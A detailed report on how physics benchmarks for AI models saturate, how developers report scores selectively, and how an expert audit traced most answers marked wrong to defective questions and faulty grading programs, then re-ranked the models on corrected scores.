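GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with full web access answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would score 25%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions on which experts agreed and most non-experts failed.

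Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, includes a physics question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to choose the energy difference that would clearly distinguish them. A state with lifetime τ has an energy uncertainty of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts (eV) for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other. The energy difference must be larger than these uncertainties. Of the four options, which range from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ eV, only 10⁻⁴ eV is large enough, so a rough estimate is sufficient.

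When GPQA came out in November 2023, the best model, GPT-4, scored 38.8% on the Diamond questions. Three years later, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%. LabIndex, a reference site on AI models and benchmarks, lists a June 2026 score that shows how far scores had risen by then.

| Date | Best model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | Akhtar and colleagues |
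| Late 2025 | Grok 4 | 87.7% | Akhtar and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.1% | LabIndex |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The top scores also moved closer together. In late 2025, 4.8 points separated first place from fifth. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, the top five scores were 95.5%, 95.2%, 94.7%, 94.4% and 93.9%. The 1.5-point gap between first and fifth corresponds to three questions. Twenty-six models from nine developers scored above 90%.

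With 198 questions, the saturation index rises only from 0.88 in late 2025 to 0.97 in September 2026, because the top five models were already close together. By the ordinary formula for independent scores, the gap between first and fifth was not significant at either date. The index does not measure the larger change, which was that the leading models had little room left to improve. The best model's error rate fell from 12.3% to 4.5% over the same period.

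The ranking of the top models now means very little. Two testers' scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one from June and one from September, differ by about 1.4 points, almost as much as the gap between first and fifth place. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for seventh on the Vals AI list, but three days later it led Artificial Analysis' overall index, which covers a much wider range of tasks.

Organizations that test models have also concluded that GPQA is saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described it as "clearly saturated" in May 2026. By September, Vals AI had stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis had removed it from its overall index, though it still publishes the scores.

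These leaderboards give one GPQA Diamond score for three sciences. A model that scores 95.5% makes nine mistakes, and the total does not show how many are in physics. The scores are good evidence that models have nearly mastered the benchmark's mix of short science questions, but a separate physics score would be better evidence about physics.

Human scores need similar care. Artificial Analysis gives PhD experts' score on GPQA Diamond as 65%, but that figure is for the full set of 448 questions. It rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. LabIndex lists 81.3% for the Diamond questions alone. The best models passed that score in 2025 and have kept improving.

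Flawed questions could still limit how high a model can score. LabIndex cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid. If 8% are invalid, a perfect solver guessing on those would score 92% plus a quarter of 8%, or 94%. To reach 96.3%, Astra would have to match the answer key on more than half of the invalid questions, even if it answered every valid one correctly.

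The total score is consistent with plausible guesses, with memorised answers, and with fewer than 8% of the questions being invalid.

Statistical screening does not settle whether an answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel found the pattern they associate with wrong keys in 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. A mistake in the key could cause this, but so could a well-designed wrong option that attracts capable models.

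### PHYBench and PHYSICS

When Qiu and colleagues released PHYBench in April 2025, they wanted to separate models that older tests no longer could. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but only 25.0% on PHYBench. The five best scores were:

| Model | Accuracy on PHYBench, spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% |
| o3 (high) | 34.8% |
| o4-mini (high) | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% |
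| o3-mini (high) | 25.0% |

On PHYBench, the gap between first and fifth was 11.9 points, or about four ordinary standard errors with 500 questions. Its saturation index is 0.47, which is moderate. The top two were only 0.7 standard errors apart, so PHYBench also separated the field better than it separated the leaders.

More than a year later, Ansari and colleagues ran three newer models on 100 of the questions. Before any corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. At face value, the best score had risen by less than ten points, and OpenAI's newer model scored eight points lower than o3 had. On Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list, by contrast, o3 scored 84.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.2%.

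The decline in OpenAI's PHYBench scores is more likely due to grading errors than to the different numbers of questions behind the two sets of scores. In the rope problem, the grader gave a correct answer zero points. After corrections, all three newer models score close to 90%.

The grader created most of the gap between the three models' uncorrected PHYBench scores. These scores are up to 20 points apart and well below 50%, which gives a saturation index of 0.41. Leaderboard data alone would therefore give the wrong impression that PHYBench ranks the models clearly and leaves ample room for improvement. Neither a survey of top scores nor a significance test can detect the grader's effect.

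Qiu and colleagues' partial-credit score can still be biased by a grader that misreads a model's preferred notation. They calculated that partial credit made their 500 problems about as informative as 1,500 marked right or wrong. But that estimate accounts for random variation between problems, not for the consistent error that such misreading adds.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced the PHYSICS benchmark in *Physics*. It contains 1,297 university-level problems in six areas, from classical mechanics to optics. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 59.9%. Artificial Analysis does not run the benchmark, and Ansari and colleagues did not audit it, although two of them, Arman Cohan and John Sous, helped create it.

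The 59.9% therefore shows what o3-mini could do in early 2025, not how much room the benchmark has now. On Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list, o3-mini scores 75.5%, 20 points below the current leaders. As a rough comparison, the three newer models in Ansari and colleagues' audit scored 78% to 87%, before corrections, on a sample of 100 questions from UGPhysics, another set of university-level problems. They would probably do much better than o3-mini on PHYSICS too, but the published score doesn't show whether their results would be close together.

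### Scores that developers leave out

Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they release a model, and their choices shape the leaderboards. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026), Agarwal and Jain compared published results for several groups of models. They found no published scores on MATH-500 or MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, for any of the four frontier models they examined: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

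Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, reportedly scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it third in the top five that Akhtar and colleagues used. It scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, which would rank about 74th on the Vals AI list. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 could conclude that it matched the best models.

Selective reporting also leaves old models at the top. In the survey, the top five for GPQA Diamond included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The list for MATH-500 was o3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 had no entry. This makes little difference on a test where o3 already scored 99.2%, but if the last reported score on a test is 60%, progress can seem to have stopped when developers have only stopped reporting.

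A missing score does not show that a benchmark is saturated or that a model is weak. Agarwal and Jain note that developers may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because another one makes their model look better. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in their comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, but had no scores on three other coding benchmarks because Anthropic had not published them.

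The survey reflects these choices because its main route for selecting benchmarks required at least five mentions in developers' reports, which favours tests that developers already found worth showing. A test that separates models well but few developers report would have been unlikely to qualify.

The scores developers publish can depend on how they ran the test. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with an uncertainty of three points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings, such as the prompt, which testers often do not report in full. This ten-point difference is more than twice the gap between the top five models a year later.

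That case does not seem typical of the best models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA Diamond scores and those developers reported for any of the top models it tested. The comparison could have missed discrepancies of a few points, which would be enough to change the order near the top. Neither Epoch AI's result nor the high scores that independent testers measured supports the idea that large exaggerations explain GPQA Diamond's saturation.

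## Expert audits of answers marked wrong

The Yale-led audit of September 2026 looked into why models scored so low on six physics benchmarks. For four of them, physicists reviewed 250 questions where the grader had marked the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. The model was at fault in 12 cases. In 143 the question or the reference solution was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer.

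John Sous, one of the audit's leaders, notes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt and 47% on HLE-Physics. If taken at face value, these scores would mean that the model gets at least half of graduate-level physics wrong. But physicists who used such models in their research had a much better opinion of them, and this discrepancy led to the audit.

### How the team chose and reviewed the answers

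Ansari and colleagues audited six benchmarks. Three of them, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, adapt existing exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote original questions for HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

To save reviewers' time, the team looked only at GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Attempts per question | Questions with no accepted answer |
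|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | Up to 5, the last with tools | 98 |
| PHYBench | 100 | Up to 5 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 1 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 1 | 22 |

On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model stopped as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so reviewers saw a question only if the grader had rejected all five answers. For PHYBench, they saw the answer that had earned the most partial credit.

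Physics PhD students saw the problem, the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, and labelled each case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. A defective question or reference solution always counted as a benchmark error, whatever the model had answered, so this label doesn't imply that the model was right.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team had no record of which answers the original graders had rejected, so specialists examined all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 CritPt challenges, with one reviewer per question. They had to sketch their own approach before reading any reference solution, and they repaired defective questions where they could. CritPt's official solutions are secret, so its reviewers derived their own.

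### Where the errors came from

| Benchmark | Cases reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total, rejected answers** | **250** | **143** | **95** | **12** |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

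Adding the 58 errors from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt to the 250 rejected answers gives 308 cases, of which 19 (6%) are model errors. This pooled figure mixes two kinds of evidence because reviewers counted a defective CritPt question even if the model's answer was acceptable.

The model's error rate on physics questions is better estimated by dividing its errors by the number of sound questions than by the 6% figure. This gives 5 of 35 on CritPt, 2 of 20 on CMT-Benchmark, 8 of 116 on HLE-Physics, and 4 of 243 across the three benchmarks that adapt existing exercises. As expected, the model errs more often on harder questions, a pattern the defects had hidden.

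The cause of a rejection depends heavily on the benchmark. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade answers with programs that compare formulas, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. HLE-Physics, which uses a language model as its judge, had only four grader errors, but at least 43% of its questions were defective.

### Defective questions and reference solutions

One HLE-Physics question has an obviously impossible reference solution. In the question, an observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

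Motion changes the angles, but relativity keeps certain combinations of them fixed. Write D₁₂ for 1 − cos θ₁₂, and so on. Going from one observer to the other multiplies each D by one factor for each of its two stars. The products D₁₂D₃₄ and D₁₄D₂₃ both contain every star once, so their ratio is the same for both observers. The first observer sees equal angles, which makes the ratio 1. For the second observer, then, D₁₄/D₃₄ = D₁₂/D₂₃. Here D₁₂ = 1 − cos 90° = 1 and D₂₃ = 1 − cos 135° = 1 + √2/2, which gives

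D₁₄/D₃₄ = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The reference solution gives −√2 because its algebra is correct but its last line contains an arithmetic error. A quick check of the sign would have caught the mistake, since 1 − cos θ is never negative.

A PHYBench problem has a similar flaw. Two spacecraft move at equal speeds relative to a medium that is itself flowing. Given their velocities v₁ and v₂ in an outside frame, the task is to find the medium's lowest possible speed u. The printed reference expression simplifies to zero. If the medium were at rest, however, the two craft would have equal speeds in the outside frame, and the problem allows them to differ. Requiring equal speeds relative to the medium gives **u**·(γ₁**v**₁ − γ₂**v**₂) = c²(γ₁ − γ₂), where γ is the usual relativistic factor. The speed u is lowest when **u** points along the vector in brackets,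 so

u = c²|γ₁ − γ₂| / |γ₁**v**₁ − γ₂**v**₂|

This matches the model's rejected answer.

Other questions lack needed information. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of quantum spins in which each neighbouring pair interacts through one of three spin components. The task is to find the number of lowest-energy states and their energy to three decimals, with the interaction strengths set to 1, but the energy formula is missing. Physicists describe such spins with either Pauli matrices σ or spin operators S = σ/2. Each interaction multiplies two of them, so using S makes every energy a quarter as large. The number of states stays the same, but the energy has two defensible values. The reviewer repaired the question by adding the formula with Pauli matrices.

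Whether this is a defect is partly a matter of judgement. Alexei Kitaev's original paper used Pauli matrices, and a strict examiner could expect a specialist to do the same. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as a benchmark error if the answer depends on it and the reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the question. Some other questions are clearly defective. One in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance, speed or energy, yet the reference solution is 33 nanoseconds.

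Questions can also fail because their wording doesn't match what the writer meant. A UGPhysics item asks whether a lightly damped oscillator can ever return to equilibrium sooner than a critically damped one, and the reference answer is no. But a critically damped oscillator released from rest approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it, while a lightly damped one passes through it in a finite time. The writer probably meant settling without overshoot.

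The share of defective questions was higher on the benchmarks with original questions: 60% on CMT-Benchmark, 43% on HLE-Physics and 38% on CritPt. On the benchmarks that adapt existing exercises, the team found defects in 13% to 26% of questions. Teachers and students have had years to find mistakes in old exercises, while few people besides the author may ever have solved a new research-level problem.

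HLE's organisers tested submitted questions on leading models and kept those that the models failed. This filter probably raised the share of defective questions. Suppose that 10 of 100 submissions have a wrong reference solution, which no model matches, and that models solve 60% of the 90 sound ones. The filter keeps 36 sound questions and all 10 defective ones, so the defective share rises from 10% to 22%.

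Careful checking does not remove every defect. Qiu and colleagues had 178 physics students write and refine problems for PHYBench, had 81 students try them, and kept 500 of the 757 problems. The Yale team still found defects in 13 of the 100 PHYBench problems with public solutions. Qiu and colleagues had themselves criticised an earlier test, OlympiadBench, after finding doubtful wording or answers in 14 of 36 sampled physics problems.

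### How PHYBench's grader works

Qiu and colleagues call their partial-credit method Expression Edit Distance. The grader extracts the model's final answer and converts it from LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, into a form the algebra software SymPy can process. SymPy then simplifies this answer and the reference answer and checks whether they are equal.

If they are not, the score depends on how many edits separate the two formula trees. Each number, variable and operation is a node, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one. If r is the number of edits divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree, then

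score = 60 − 100r for r below 0.6, and 0 above that

In the example where a wrong answer earns 47 points, the reference is 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, which simplifies to 2m(gl + 2v₀²)/l and has 15 nodes. The wrong answer, 2mg + 2mv₀²/l, simplifies to 2m(gl + v₀²)/l. Only the inner 2 and its multiplication sign are missing, so r = 2/15 and the score is 60 − 13.3, or about 47. Deleting a larger branch counts as fewer edits than the branch has nodes, because a missing term often reflects a single physical oversight. Deleting a branch with 10 nodes, for instance, counts as 8 edits.

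This design should easily handle the rope problem from the start of the report. SymPy normally rewrites P/(3√6) as √6 P/18 automatically, and setting P = 1 gives 0.136 for both. But the correct answer got zero. The most likely explanation is that the grader failed before the comparison, since it gives zero whenever it cannot extract, convert or process an answer. Qiu and colleagues blame such failures on the model for using the wrong format. That is reasonable for testing whether a model follows instructions, but it makes the physics score depend partly on formatting.

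PRISM-Physics has the same weakness. In one problem, a diver enters the water at speed V₀ and slows under a drag force bv². The program gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answer zero, although it differed from the reference solution only in trivial ways. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the speed at depth x as V₀e^(−bx/m) where the reference had V₀e^(−(b/m)x), and "≈ 5.76 m" where the reference had "= 5.76 m".

The audit data allow a rough estimate of r, the share of correct answers that a grader rejects. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer was correct and that its question was sound.

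| Benchmark | Grader | Accepted | Correct but rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Language model | 104 | 4 | 4% |
| UGPhysics | Program, then language model | 78 | 3 | 4% |
| PHYBench | Program | 44 | 40 | 48% |
| PRISM-Physics | Program | 26 | 48 | 65% |

The PHYBench figure would probably be higher with a single attempt, because the model had five chances to give its answer in a form the program could read.

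### Does partial credit make a test more informative?

The claim that partial credit lets PHYBench's 500 problems do the work of 1,500 rests on a 204% improvement in what Qiu and colleagues call sample efficiency. They divided each score's standard error by the score itself to get a relative error, and then compared the two scoring methods:

efficiency = (relative error of accuracy / relative error of partial credit)²

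Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 36.65% with a standard error of 1.97 points, a relative error of 5.4%. Its partial-credit score was 49.40 with a standard error of 1.71, a relative error of 3.5%. The squared ratio of these relative errors gives an efficiency of about 2.4. The average efficiency over 19 models is 3.04, an improvement of 204%.

The trouble with this measure is that it improves whenever scores go up. Giving every model 50 free points would shrink all the relative errors without helping to tell any two models apart. What matters for a ranking is the gap between two models divided by the standard error of that gap. Their published figures, treated as independent scores, give a much less consistent picture:

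| Models compared | Gap in standard errors, accuracy | Gap in standard errors, partial credit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (high) | 0.75 | 1.28 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 (high) and o4-mini (high) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Partial credit helped a lot in the first comparison, slightly in the second and not at all in the third. All these models also scored below 37%, so they had many wrong answers that could earn partial credit. A model that solves 90% of the problems has few such answers.

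### Other studies of graders

Much current research on graders concerns training, where a grader's verdicts serve as the model's rewards. Most of this research uses mathematics, but its graders also compare an answer with a reference.

Rule-based graders often reject right answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for graders in mathematics and engineering, includes a case in which a program rejects "4pi" because the reference answer is "4π". In *StudyBench* (2026), a program checked 6,720 answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a language model rechecked the ones the program rejected. The program accepted 739 answers and the language model accepted another 1,753, so the program accepted only 30% of the answers that either one judged correct. That percentage would be too low if the language model accepted wrong answers.

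There is evidence that language models are often too lenient as graders. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies of model graders, cites one with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. Specialised graders were more accurate than general language models but still missed valid variants of correct answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, was strict rather than lenient, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

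The kind of answer affects how much the choice of grader matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rewards from each type of grader. The resulting models performed about equally well when the answers were mostly numerical or otherwise simple, but differed a lot when the answers were complex mathematical expressions. Physics problems that ask for a formula are closer to the complex case, which fits the high rejection rates on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

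*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find some grader errors without human judgement. A tester rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, for example √6 P/18 as P/(3√6), and submits it. If the grader rejects it, the grader is wrong. A tester can also change the meaning, for example by dropping a factor of 2, and see whether the grader still accepts the answer. Benchmark developers could run both checks on their whole answer key before release. The paper also points out that scores depend on the grader's configuration, which published results almost never specify.

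The leniency of language models matters for the audit itself, because Ansari and colleagues recalculated all their scores with a language-model judge adapted from HLE. They chose this judge because only 4 of the 98 rejections they reviewed for it were grader errors. That figure does not cover wrong answers the judge accepted. It also makes the judge look more accurate than it was on sound questions, because 86 of the 98 rejections were on defective ones. Of the 12 rejections on sound questions, four were mistaken. In one, the model had given a formula for the force between the ends of a polymer, followed by its simpler form for small extensions. The simpler form matched the reference answer except for a minus sign, which only indicated that the force was attractive.

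### The model's real mistakes

Fifteen of the 19 model errors were on the three benchmarks with original, expert-written questions. Ansari and colleagues report that on such questions, models still sometimes answer a related question instead of the one asked, overlook cases that the problem allows, or apply a known result where its conditions don't hold.

There are simple analogues in elementary physics, where a student can do the algebra correctly and still give an incomplete or inaccurate answer. A student who is asked for every launch angle that hits a target may give the low one and forget the high one. Another may apply the textbook formula for a pendulum's period to a pendulum released from horizontal and get a period about 15% too short, because the formula holds only for small swings.

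Earlier models made similar errors. Qiu and colleagues traced the first mistake in solutions by seven models available in early 2025, and found that most of the models usually understood the situation but then reasoned incorrectly. Typically, the models introduced an equation that did not apply, such as conservation of angular momentum in a system where a magnetic field exerts a torque. Algebra mistakes were much rarer. The newer models make far fewer mistakes, but those that remain still seem to come more from choosing the wrong physics than from calculating incorrectly.

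Questions with one definite answer also leave out much of what physicists do. Sous reports that models working on a research project drift, forget earlier results and struggle to identify a useful next step. The audit team had GPT-based agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### How far to trust the attribution

Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers, and they disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. The other 54 answers had only one reviewer.

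A disagreement rate of 29% is high, but most of the disputes don't affect the main finding. In 34 of the 56 disputes, one reviewer blamed the question or its reference solution and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors and none were already among the 12, model errors would account for 34 of 250, or 14%. The split between benchmark and grader errors is less certain, especially on PRISM-Physics, where reviewers disagreed on 19 of 51 answers.

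This calculation cannot account for mistakes that reviewers shared. Everyone who reviewed these answers saw an AI-written preliminary review, which could have pushed two people towards the same wrong label. The simplest test would be to have new reviewers label a sample without seeing that review. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. If a reviewer's tool and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake on a CritPt problem, and the reviewer missed it, the wrong answer would have become the new reference solution.

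The selection of cases probably had a larger effect. A model that solves a sound question 70% of the time has a 0.2% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.3⁵), whereas a wrong reference solution can cause a rejection every time. Requiring five failures on HLE-Physics and PHYBench therefore removed most of the model's occasional mistakes and kept the defective questions. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed about a fifth of its attempts at the HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, far more than would be expected from eight model errors in 202 questions. The selection rule cannot explain the whole result, because the model had one attempt per question on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and only 1 of the 96 rejections there was a model error.

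The team also did not review the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. Some of those answers may be wrong and some of the questions defective, so the audit could find points the model had lost unfairly but not points it had gained unfairly. Because the cases came from one model's failures, the audit also missed defects that caused only Claude or Gemini to fail. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less one-sided way to choose questions for expert review, by screening them statistically using many models' answers, as Land and Bikel did.

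A separate correction of CritPt supports the finding that many of its questions are defective. Anthropic had experts revise the wording of 31 of the 71 challenges (44%), while the Yale team found defects in 21 of 56 (38%). Anthropic has an interest in its models scoring well. The Yale-led audit lists funding from the university and from Jump Trading, a trading firm that employs two of its authors, but none from an AI developer.

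None of the six benchmarks' developers appears to have published a direct reply. Zhu and colleagues last revised their CritPt paper in May 2026, four months before the audit came out. The PHYBench team did not supply its unpublished solutions when the auditors asked for them, so 400 of its 500 problems remain unchecked.

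## How corrected scores change the comparison of models

After the reviewers labelled the errors, Ansari and colleagues scored the models again. They dropped the defective questions from four benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired 48 defective questions and dropped three. One language model graded the answers on all the corrected benchmarks.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent, before and after correction. All figures are mean@4 except the uncorrected CritPt scores, which are mean@5 results from Artificial Analysis. The spread is the gap between the best and worst of the three models, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

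| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 20.0 → 2.6 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 5.5 → 9.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 8.3 → 4.3 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.6 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 6.3 → 13.8 |
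| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 10.5 → 9.2 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 14.6 → 32.9 |

All 18 scores rose, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol led on four of the six benchmarks before correction and on all six afterwards. The spread shrank on three benchmarks and grew on the other three.

### A 20-point gap that disappeared

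On the uncorrected PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 questions, that gap is about three standard errors and would have passed an ordinary significance test. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last place to first, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini. Each model made 348 attempts at the remaining questions, so this lead is one accepted answer. The 2.6 points between first and third are also well within the noise, so the three models are best treated as tied.

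Most of the change came from replacing the grader. PHYBench's grading program had marked 106 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 400 answers correct. Even if all 106 were on the 87 questions that remained, the model's uncorrected score on those questions would have been 30.5%, about 60 points below its corrected score.

By the same arithmetic, the program graded the models unevenly. If the models did equally well in both rounds and the accepted answers were right, it rejected at least 66% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers and between 41% and 57% of Gemini's.

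On PRISM-Physics, the program rejected so many answers that no model scored above 13%, which limited how much the scores could differ. After correction, the three models stayed in the same order, but the spread of their scores grew to 9.8 points, or about two standard errors.

### The hidden ceiling on HLE-Physics

HLE-Physics looked like a test with plenty of room. The best of the three models averaged 47.3%, and its pass@4 was 55.9%. But reviewers judged 86 of the 202 questions defective. A solver who answers every other question correctly and fails all 86 gets

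116/202 = 57.4%

GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 was only 1.5 points below this.

The comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because a solver can occasionally match a faulty reference solution. The published percentages allow an estimate of how often this happened. GPT-5.6 Sol had 382 accepted answers in 808 attempts at the full set, and 365 in 464 attempts at the questions that remained after the defective ones were removed. If it did equally well on the remaining questions in both rounds, the other 17 accepted answers were on defective questions. The table also includes Kimi K3, one of three open models that the team tested as well.

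| Model | Accepted, all 202 questions | Accepted, 116 retained questions | Difference, attributed to the 86 dropped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 382 | 365 | 17 (5% of attempts) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 380 | 351 | 29 (8%) |
| Kimi K3 | 380 | 338 | 42 (12%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 331 | 301 | 30 (9%) |

Before correction, the first three models were practically tied at 47%. After correction, they scored 78.7%, 75.6% and 72.8%. They had been tied because the models that did better on the retained questions did worse on the dropped ones.

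The corrected scores also left room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 91.4% of the retained questions correctly at least once, but its average was 13 points lower, so it was often unreliable on questions it could solve. On 19 of the 116 questions, at most one of its four answers was accepted. One of these requires the sum of three symmetry factors, which are counting factors for diagrams in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192.

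### Does dropping questions favour the model that failed them?

On the four benchmarks where the team dropped questions, it reviewed only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which could favor that model over Gemini. If GPT-5.6 Sol happens to match a faulty reference solution and Gemini answers correctly, nobody reviews the question, so it stays in the test and Gemini loses a point. If Gemini matches the faulty solution and GPT-5.6 Sol answers correctly, reviewers find the fault and drop the question.

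Ansari and colleagues reply that GPT-5.6 Sol often gave correct solutions to the questions they dropped, so these are not simply the questions it can't do. They also used separate runs to choose the questions and to score the models, so one unlucky run could not both remove a question and lower the uncorrected score.

The reply defends the model's own corrected score well but the ranking less convincingly, because it does not cover faults that lowered only the other models' scores. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.2 points to 3.0. If the two models had done equally well on the dropped questions, dropping them would have raised the lead only to 0.4. The other 2.6 points arose because Fable had more accepted answers than Sol on those questions.

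Whether Fable deserved credit for those answers depends on the defect in each problem. It deserved none for matching a wrong reference solution. If a question was ambiguous and Fable chose the reading the question's author intended, its answer deserved as much credit as any other.

The effect is small compared with the rise in scores, but it can decide first place when scores are close. GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini by one accepted answer on PHYBench and four on UGPhysics, both of which used this selection rule. A second audit that started from Gemini's or Fable's failures could easily reverse those results.

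CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are better evidence on this point because reviewers examined every question they had chosen, regardless of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and repaired nearly all of the defective ones. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable and Gemini on both benchmarks before and after the repairs. After the repairs, it led Fable by 2 points on CMT-Benchmark and 9 on CritPt. With about 50 questions, neither difference is significant if the scores are treated as independent.

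### Where correction widened the gaps

On CritPt, the spread between the three models more than doubled, from 14.6 to 32.9 points. The open models show the same pattern. Besides Kimi K3, the team tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a faster model, and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized one.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.0 → 72.8 | 31.8 → 51.1 | 24.3 → 38.8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.5 → 84.2 | 45.0 → 60.7 | 27.5 → 54.6 |
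| CritPt | 23.4 → 66.7 | 15.4 → 40.3 | 5.4 → 28.2 |

Kimi K3 had the highest uncorrected score of the six models on CMT-Benchmark, half a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but ranked third after correction. Qwen3.8-27B stayed far behind on every benchmark, and correction widened its gap to GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt from 27 points to 59.

These results are some of the best evidence that the corrections did more than make the tests easier. A judge that accepted almost anything would have raised the weak models' scores close to those of the strong ones. But the corrected CritPt separates strong from weak models much better than the original does, even though its best score is far higher.

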